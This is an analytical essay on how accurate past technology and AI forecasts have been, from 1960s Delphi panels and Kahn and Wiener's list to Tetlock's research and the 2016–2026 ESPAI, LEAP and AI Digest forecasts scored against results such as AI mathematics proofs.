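No program could read a wide range of test questions in ordinary English and answer most of them until the large language models of the 2020s, about thirty years after the panel's median date. Brain implants now let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech through a computer, but these restore lost abilities, and the forecast was about extending a person's intelligence.

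The panels were also too confident. For events they expected by 2000, the date by which members were 90% sure an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they gave it a 50% chance. The median forecast put the IQ machine 26 years away, so at that ratio the panel would have been 90% sure of it by about 2011. Even Watson, the computer that won *Jeopardy* that year, could not have taken an IQ test.

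Members disagreed more about distant events. Gordon and Helmer found that if the median date was *x* years away, the middle half of the dates ran on average from about ⅔*x* to 1⅔*x* years away. For an event expected in 2000, that meant 1988 to 2024. If the pattern held for an event expected in a century, the middle half would run from 67 to 167 years away. The range measures only how much experts disagree, and the whole group can still be wrong. For the IQ machine, even the late end of the range was twenty years too early.

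Gordon and Helmer combined the forecasts into pictures of the world in 1984 and 2000. The 1984 picture included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The 2000 picture included a crewed landing on Mars and large ocean farms producing food. The space forecasters had mostly assumed that governments would keep to their timetables. A Moon base may well have been feasible by 1984, but nobody paid for one. By contrast, the population panel expected growth to slow and forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few.

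### What computer scientists expected in 1973 and 2006

The most famous early predictions about AI came from two of the field's founders, and both were badly wrong. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

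Their colleagues were more careful, at least by the early 1970s. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. It asked how many years it would take to produce computing with "intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reprint the results:

| Years until adult human level | Answers |
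|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 50 | 19 |
| More than 50 | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom label these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62. They make more sense as numbers of people, with five of the 67 not answering. On that reading, 18 people expected human-level machines within twenty years and were wrong. The median answer was fifty years, or about 2022. AI had not reached adult human level in all areas by then, and the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed that year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060. Still, fifty years was a much better answer than Simon's twenty, and the largest group, the 25 who chose more than fifty, were right.

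The poll came at a bad time for the field. Hubert Dreyfus had just published *What Computers Can't Do*, and in Britain the Lighthill report had severely criticised AI research. The computer scientists may have been more cautious than Simon and Minsky because the mood had changed. Or they may always have been more cautious but not said so, since a researcher who thinks human-level AI is a long way off has little reason to announce it. No similar poll exists from the mid-1960s to show which explanation is right.

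By 2006, forecasts had become even more cautious. In a poll at the Dartmouth anniversary conference, 100 of 123 voters said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Of the other 23, six expected it within ten years and were wrong, and three chose 11 to 25 years, which gives them until 2031. The remaining answers can't be scored before 2056, and "never" can be refuted but not confirmed.

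Attendees at the same conference voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Of 110 voters, 12 expected this within ten years, which was too early, and 44 chose more than fifty years. Only 15 (14%) chose "never", compared with 41% on the broader question about intelligence. Many people evidently thought that scientists would come to understand how thought is organised, but that machines would still fall short of some part of human intelligence.

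The developers of today's leading AI trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and produced systems with many human abilities without first working out how the brain achieves them. A voter in 2006 could have been right that brain science would progress slowly and still have drawn the wrong conclusion about AI.

Seventeen years after the Dartmouth vote, the ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, 41 years after that vote. They were different people answering a different question, but if they are right, most of the Dartmouth voters were too pessimistic, whereas Simon and Minsky had been far too optimistic.

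### Scoring lists of predictions

A few researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), the historian George Wise compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. He found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped very little, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. People who predicted that things would stay the same were no more accurate than people who predicted change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

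The most closely studied list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he helped found the Hudson Institute and took up long-range forecasting there. The book lists 100 innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century, from the use of computers throughout business to human hibernation lasting months or years.

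Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade each forecast independently:

1. A truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. A good prediction that came true
3. Not yet
4. Wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. This is a strict rule. If seven judges thought a forecast had come true and gave it a 2, but an eighth gave it a 3, it would average 2.125 and fail. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that averages are not really suited to grades like these, but guesses that another method would give much the same overall picture.

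The score depended heavily on the subject. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, so the other fields together must have scored below 45%. Satellite broadcasts directly to homes were among the best-rated forecasts, and excavation with nuclear explosives was among the worst. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that projecting the then-recent pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kay also notes that automated grocery stores were feasible but people didn't want them, so some forecasts were wrong about adoption rather than feasibility.

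The 80% success rate of earlier computer forecasts is a poor guide to the accuracy of superhuman AI forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's correct forecasts were mostly of cheaper and more widespread versions of machines that existed in 1967. Computing power grew steadily for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend. The 1964 panel was wrong by decades about the machine with a high IQ, which depended on software that nobody knew how to write. Forecasters have even less of a trend to extend for molecular assemblers, and the early dates predicted for them have also passed.

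Muehlhauser also asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or that they gave most of them a good chance, perhaps 65–90% each. A second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, helps to settle which they meant. They considered these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", so the odds could be as high as five to one in favour, a probability of 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the 100 innovations on the first list a better than 83% chance. At least 83 of them should then have come true, but 45 did.

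That is extreme overconfidence. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions are right about 70–80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 "very likely" innovations is hard to reconcile with their statement that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

The 45% is probably too harsh a measure for expectations about the next hundred years. Albright's judges assessed whether each innovation had arrived by the end of the twentieth century, so one that came in 2010 would count as a failure. Some of the forecasts they marked "not yet" may still come true.

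### Why so few forecasts can be scored

Organisations in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan took up RAND's Delphi method, and RAND later reported that they had published hundreds of studies using it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence of how accurate such forecasts were but learned very little. He found no study that scored a large and varied collection of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and avoided serious flaws. He commissioned a new study, but it had many of the same problems.

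Vague wording is the most common problem. The 1964 report stated that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a program would count if it only did well on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Gordon and Helmer had given their panel a much more precise item, with a minimum score, but lost that precision in their summary. The same report forecast a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet had thousands of users long before it had billions, so that forecast could have come true in any of several decades.

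Some forecasts are precise enough to check. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. But scoring forecasts only as right or wrong hides how close they were. Most also come without a stated probability, which makes a forecaster's success rate hard to interpret. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time did well if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each 90%.

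There is usually nothing to compare the results with, either. A forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only obvious things. To find out whether Kahn and Wiener had special insight, one would need to know how likely other educated people in 1967 thought the same 100 innovations were, and nobody asked them. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran and funded even the most prominent studies never checked whether the forecasts came true.

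### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The experts contradicted one another considerably. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

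Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which people still quote, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had set up and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed. AI Impacts' analysis of public predictions found large differences between groups, with AGI researchers expecting human-level AI decades earlier than people outside the field. This removes the main evidence that AI researchers know no more about the subject than anybody else, but it doesn't show that their predictions are more accurate, because the deadlines for most of them haven't passed.

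Grace's correction concerns the comparison between groups, so the cluster at 15 to 25 years still needs an explanation. Twenty years is a convenient distance for a public prediction because it is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that the predictor may have retired before anyone checks. The database also contains what people chose to publish, and it appears to count Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists as one prediction, which would give them no more weight than one enthusiast. The polls don't show the same cluster, since most of Michie's respondents and most voters at Dartmouth chose fifty years or more.

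In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". That period ended in 2023 without any AI that was vastly better than people across all fields. But Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still a few years away.

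Repeated failures of predictions that AI would arrive in twenty years are only limited evidence against current ones. If people say "in twenty years" every year and AI does eventually arrive, one year's prediction will be correct. Judging whether this year's is correct requires examining the reasons behind it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins to do this with case studies of five well-known predictions, including the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's criticism of the field.

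### Just in time for the predictor?

According to a popular theory, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that a great breakthrough will come just before they die, because they hope to benefit from it. Some famous forecasts fit the theory very well. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and expects human-level AI in 2029, when he will be 81. Moravec, born the same year, expected personal computers to match the brain's computing power at about the same date. Vinge would have been 78 or 79 at the end of his thirty-year forecast.

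These examples prove little, because people remember them for fitting the theory. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, born in 1954, doesn't fit it, since he gave a date more than a century away. A forty-year-old who makes the usual twenty-year prediction will also name a date within their own lifetime, whether or not they are thinking about death.

Comparing forecasts by age is a better test. If people chose dates to suit their own lifespans, a 30-year-old researcher would typically give a date about thirty years later than a 60-year-old would. In the ESPAI, years in the field, which should roughly track age, had no significant effect on HLMI dates. The groups compared were small, but a gap of decades would probably still have shown up.

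Large surveys also produce many dates that are too late to benefit the people who give them. Few of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 can expect to be alive in 2125, their median date for emulating a human brain. Few of the AI researchers can expect to be alive in 2116, their median date for the full automation of labour. Wishful thinking therefore can't explain the typical survey answer, though it may well influence some enthusiasts, especially those who hope to be uploaded.

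### What Tetlock's research covers

The best evidence on expert forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who avoided most of the problems on Muehlhauser's list. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Each question had a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which would happen, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts gave each outcome a probability, so Tetlock could compare their forecasts with those of a "dart-throwing chimp", which would give each of these three outcomes a one-third chance.

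On average, the experts did little better than random guessing, and simple statistical rules beat them. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worst, while those who drew on many sources and readily changed their minds did better. Specializing in the country or subject gave hardly any advantage, as Wise also found for technology.

Part of Tetlock's scoring measured calibration, by squaring the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. A score of 0.01 therefore means a typical gap of 10 percentage points, and 0.04 means 20 points. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed, though people often cite the results as proof that expert forecasts become worthless after five years.

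Tetlock's forecasters looked up to 25 years ahead, but few of their longer forecasts had come due by his 2005 book, so its "long-term" results were mostly for three to five years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects, but nobody knows whether AI or brain emulation is one of them.

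Most forecasts in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, were for only one to six months ahead. A record of such short-range forecasts is a good reason to trust the LEAP panel's superforecasters on next year's election, but a much weaker reason to trust their median date of 2047 for AGI.

The subjects differ as well. Elections and wars happen often, so a forecaster can start from how frequently they have turned out a certain way. Nobody has built a molecular assembler or emulated a human brain, so a forecaster has to decide which past inventions these technologies resemble. Tetlock's experts also received no results from his studies while they were making their forecasts. Today's forecasters can learn from those results and practise giving probabilities on questions that resolve quickly.

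In one respect a century is easier to forecast than five years. A political forecaster has to say what will be true at a certain time, because a government that falls can return to power. An invention usually stays invented, so a forecaster who gives it a hundred years can be decades off on the timing and still be right. The 1964 panel's thirty-year error about the IQ machine would hardly matter over a century. But fusion power and human hibernation were also on the lists of the 1960s, and forecasters then had no reliable way to tell which items would be late and which would never come.

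## How have recent AI forecasts compared with what happened?

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their largest error was in mathematics, where AI did in 2026 what researchers had given a 50% chance of happening by 2050. Some older forecasts, mainly about robots and computer games, predicted faster progress than occurred. The record covers only ten years, so it is weak evidence about the next hundred.

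### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts in both ESPAI and LEAP can already be checked against what happened. In February 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the first ESPAI's forecasts for narrow tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Epoch AI scored forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through the website AI Digest.

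In this table, "too slow" means that forecasters expected slower progress than there was.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: 50% chance by 2020 of beating the best players at Angry Birds | 2016 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Too fast |
| ESPAI: 50% chance by early 2022 of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Too fast |
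| ESPAI: 50% chance by 2026 of writing simple, readable Python code from examples | 2016 | Achieved by February 2023 | Too slow |
| Tournament: gold medal in the mathematics olympiad by 2025 (experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3%) | 2022 | Achieved in July 2025 | Too slow |
| ESPAI: 50% chance by 2050 of solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem without more human input | 2023 | Proofs in October and November 2026, at least one with human guidance | Too slow |
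| AI Digest: 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest: $16 billion in yearly revenue for three AI companies by the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
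| LEAP: 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or gives substantial help | 2025 | Proof in November 2026 | Too slow, though above 50% |
| LEAP: 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too slow |
| LEAP: AI handles 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Probably too slow |

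These rows are a selection, and several of the errors have the same cause, so counting them doesn't give a success rate.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

In the 2023 ESPAI, about 250 researchers forecast when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems and "solve one without more input from humans". The question's example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. Grace and colleagues report that the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

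That is three years later than the same survey's date for HLMI, which is hard to reconcile because HLMI covers every task, including mathematicians' work on open problems. But different groups answered the two questions, as with the dates for tasks and jobs.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the proof the next day and announced the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

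On a strict reading, this proof doesn't meet the ESPAI milestone, because Alpöge guided the approach part of the way. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests his contribution mattered most at the beginning, but choosing a promising approach can be a large part of solving a problem.

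OpenAI's proofs may fit the wording better. Scott Aaronson, who guessed in 2008 that human-level AI was centuries away or more, describes one of them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). It proves the Unique Games Conjecture and was released on 6 October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate answers is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to two more problems, which Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One was to find a faster kind of algorithm for linear programming, which people use to plan things like deliveries and factory production.

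None of these is a Millennium Prize problem, but the ESPAI question required only a long-standing unsolved problem. The linear programming problem clearly qualifies, since the mathematician Steve Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's researchers gave "more input". Giving a model the problem and plenty of computing time wouldn't count, but reading its failed attempts and suggesting a different approach would.

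This matters less because Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. After the proofs of October and November 2026, it would be hard to argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could solve a famous problem without human help by the end of 2027. The milestone has therefore probably been reached about 24 years before its 50% date. If unaided proofs took another ten years, the forecast would still have been 14 years too late.

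Two other forecasts covered almost the same event under different rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, whose median forecast was December 2035.

| Question | Human help | Other conditions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | None after receiving the list | A leading laboratory could do it within a year | Probably met |
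| LEAP 2025 | Allowed, if the AI's part was substantial | The Clay Institute must report a solution | Met in substance |
| Metaculus | None | A peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof | Not met |

LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in August and September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that their median was 60% by 2040, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. If AI's share of the work is in doubt, five mathematicians will vote on whether its contribution was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The Clay Institute normally waits at least two years after publication before it considers awarding a prize. If it also waits that long to report a solution, LEAP's version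 of the question for the end of 2027 could resolve as "no" even if AI has helped solve a problem by then.

The 60% was a fairly bold forecast. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize problem in 25 years, and at that rate the chance of anyone solving another by the end of 2040 was about 46%, with or without AI. But the proof came in the second of the fifteen years. Suppose an expert thought a solution equally likely in every year until one arrived. These are the chances that such an expert would have given for a solution by 20 November 2026:

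| Chance by the end of 2040 | Implied chance by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 81% | 12% |

Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even smaller share of the probability. So the proof probably surprised most of the optimists too, though their forecasts were much closer than those of the people who gave 30%. One event isn't enough to show that 30% was unreasonable, because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

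### Experts against superforecasters

The 2022 tournament is the best comparison so far between experts and superforecasters. On AI, both groups expected too little, but the superforecasters did worse. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
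| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal in the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Part of the reason may be that the experts also expected more from other technologies. They thought making hydrogen with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, but both expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The experts' lead on AI may therefore come as much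 from general optimism about technology as from knowledge of the subject.

Forecasters could also earn good overall scores by expecting little to happen, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, and another that current trends would continue. But the first rule would have been completely wrong about the olympiad. A forecaster with a good overall score can still miss the development that matters most for the next century.

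The Forecasting Research Institute took the median of the participants' forecasts for each question and found that it was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But a median cannot correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and almost everyone in the tournament thought the olympiad medal was unlikely.

Superforecasters have since become less sceptical of AI. Among LEAP panellists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 out of 10, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Good forecasters are supposed to change their minds after new evidence, but this also makes their 2022 forecasts a poor guide to how accurate their current ones will be.

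### Coding, hacking and revenue

Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected unusually rapid progress, and they forecast scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was within a percentage point of the actual score. They slightly overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, in which AI fixes faults in real software.

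Their biggest error on a benchmark was for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. They forecast that AI would score 62%, and it scored 82%. Some of them thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these could attract attention from regulators, so the forecast was partly about what companies would publish, not just what AI could do.

Revenue surprised them even more. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from that level. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have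 given only $19.2 billion.

Besides underestimating how much people would pay for AI, they overestimated how much people would worry about it. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

LEAP's experts were less accurate on programming. In late 2025 they forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

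The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and 33% meant solving five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one AI only from three to five. The forecast was still clearly too slow, since a single new model reached the 2030 figure within a few weeks.

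The experts' forecasts for METR's measure of task length were closer, at least at first. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected, with over seven months left. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the year-end figure will almost certainly be higher than the forecast.

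### Forecasts that expected too much

The 2016 ESPAI had a more mixed record. Rethink Priorities checked 32 narrow tasks and judged that AI had done ten of them by February 2023. The survey's forecasts implied about nine, but they were often wrong about which ones.

Eight tasks had reached their 50% date by the time of the check, and AI had done four of them, the number expected. The four it had not done were three computer-game tasks and folding laundry. AI also did six other tasks before their 50% date of 2026. Five of these involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, and the sixth was making a video of a scene from a new angle. The researchers had overestimated robots and game-playing programs and underestimated language models.

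Rethink Priorities also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a task that AI has done and 0 for one it hasn't. A lower score is better. The researchers scored 0.21, while answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The score worsened to 0.26 when Rethink Priorities multiplied all the expected waits by 1.5, and to 0.29 when it divided them by 1.5, so the researchers' overall sense of how fast AI would progress was about right.

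However, someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21:

0.31 × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.21

Nobody could have known in advance that 31% was the right figure, but the comparison suggests that the researchers knew roughly how much AI would achieve but much less about what it would achieve. Their true score may be somewhat better, because Rethink Priorities mostly rounded their forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Some of Rethink Priorities' judgements are also debatable. For StarCraft II, it first counted AI's victories over professionals as a success, then reversed that decision because the program had beaten one of the very best players only under restrictions.

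AI was forecast to have a 50% chance of doing each of two more physical tasks by 2026: building any LEGO set from instructions, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. It had done neither by February 2023, but the forecast date had not yet arrived.

Later surveys suggest that the 2016 forecasts were generally too early. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks, and for 15 of them researchers gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. They also gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. For truck drivers, the date by which they saw a 50% chance of automation moved from 2027 to about 2035.

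A later forecast doesn't show what happened, though, and some of the delay comes from the way the survey works. If people say that a task is "five years" away in both 2016 and 2023, the forecast date moves from 2021 to 2028 even though their answer is the same. The organisers also kept tasks in the survey after AI had mastered them, and a respondent's fitted curve can't give a date in the past, so for those tasks the error is in the newer forecast. For example, Rethink Priorities judged that AI could already play poker well enough to win the World Series, yet the 2023 survey still produced a future date for it.

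A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post noticed the same problem in the 2022 survey. Researchers had predicted that AI would take five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had clearly reached before the survey. The commenter suspected that the 2016 group had done well by luck. The evidence for delays is stronger for laundry and driving than for the other tasks, because robots improved more slowly than language models in those years.

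### Why ten years say little about a hundred

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relation to their views about risks up to 2100. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about HLMI, because one thinks high scores mean it is close and the other thinks the tests leave out most of what HLMI requires. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades.

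The results that can be checked also depend on one another. The experts gave all four AI results in the tournament higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single result. Treated as one, they favour the experts by only two to four times. If they were unrelated, the factors could be multiplied together to give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

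*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's 2026 review, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration. With few forecasts, an overconfident forecaster can look well calibrated by luck. Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance each, when the true chance is 60%. There is about a 17% chance that eight or more of them happen, which would make the forecaster look perfectly calibrated or even too cautious. If the events are related, such a lucky result is more likely. RAND also notes that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, so forecasts of benchmark scores can rarely test whether someone can predict further ahead than that.

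RAND finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and treats this agreement between independent methods as stronger evidence. That seems a little generous, because the people behind all three were watching the same new AI systems. Their agreement shows that the progress impressed almost everyone, but they could all have inferred too much from it.

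The tasks in these forecasts are also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a proof in Lean or run a program to see if it works, and developers can use the same checks to train their models. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a good machine-learning paper by 2042 and solve a famous mathematics problem by 2050. AI seems to have solved such a problem first, since expert reviewers were still rejecting AI-written papers in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of the work HLMI would have to do is open-ended, physical or both.

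The mathematics milestone shows how badly one success can mislead. Researchers expected it to take 27 years, and it took about three. Shortening the 24-year wait for HLMI in the same proportion would give

24 × 3.1 ÷ 27 ≈ 2.8 years

from the 2023 survey, or the summer of 2026. That date has passed, and machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. The proofs are a good reason to expect HLMI earlier than 2047, but they can't show how much earlier.

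Definitions can also change or be misread between a forecast and its outcome. The AI Digest survey included OpenAI's rating of how dangerously persuasive its models are, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast. RAND's review describes ESPAI's date for full automation as requiring "economic deployment", although that date is for feasibility, not adoption. If careful reviewers can misread a definition after three years, people in 2116 may well disagree about what forecasters meant in 2023.

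The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.
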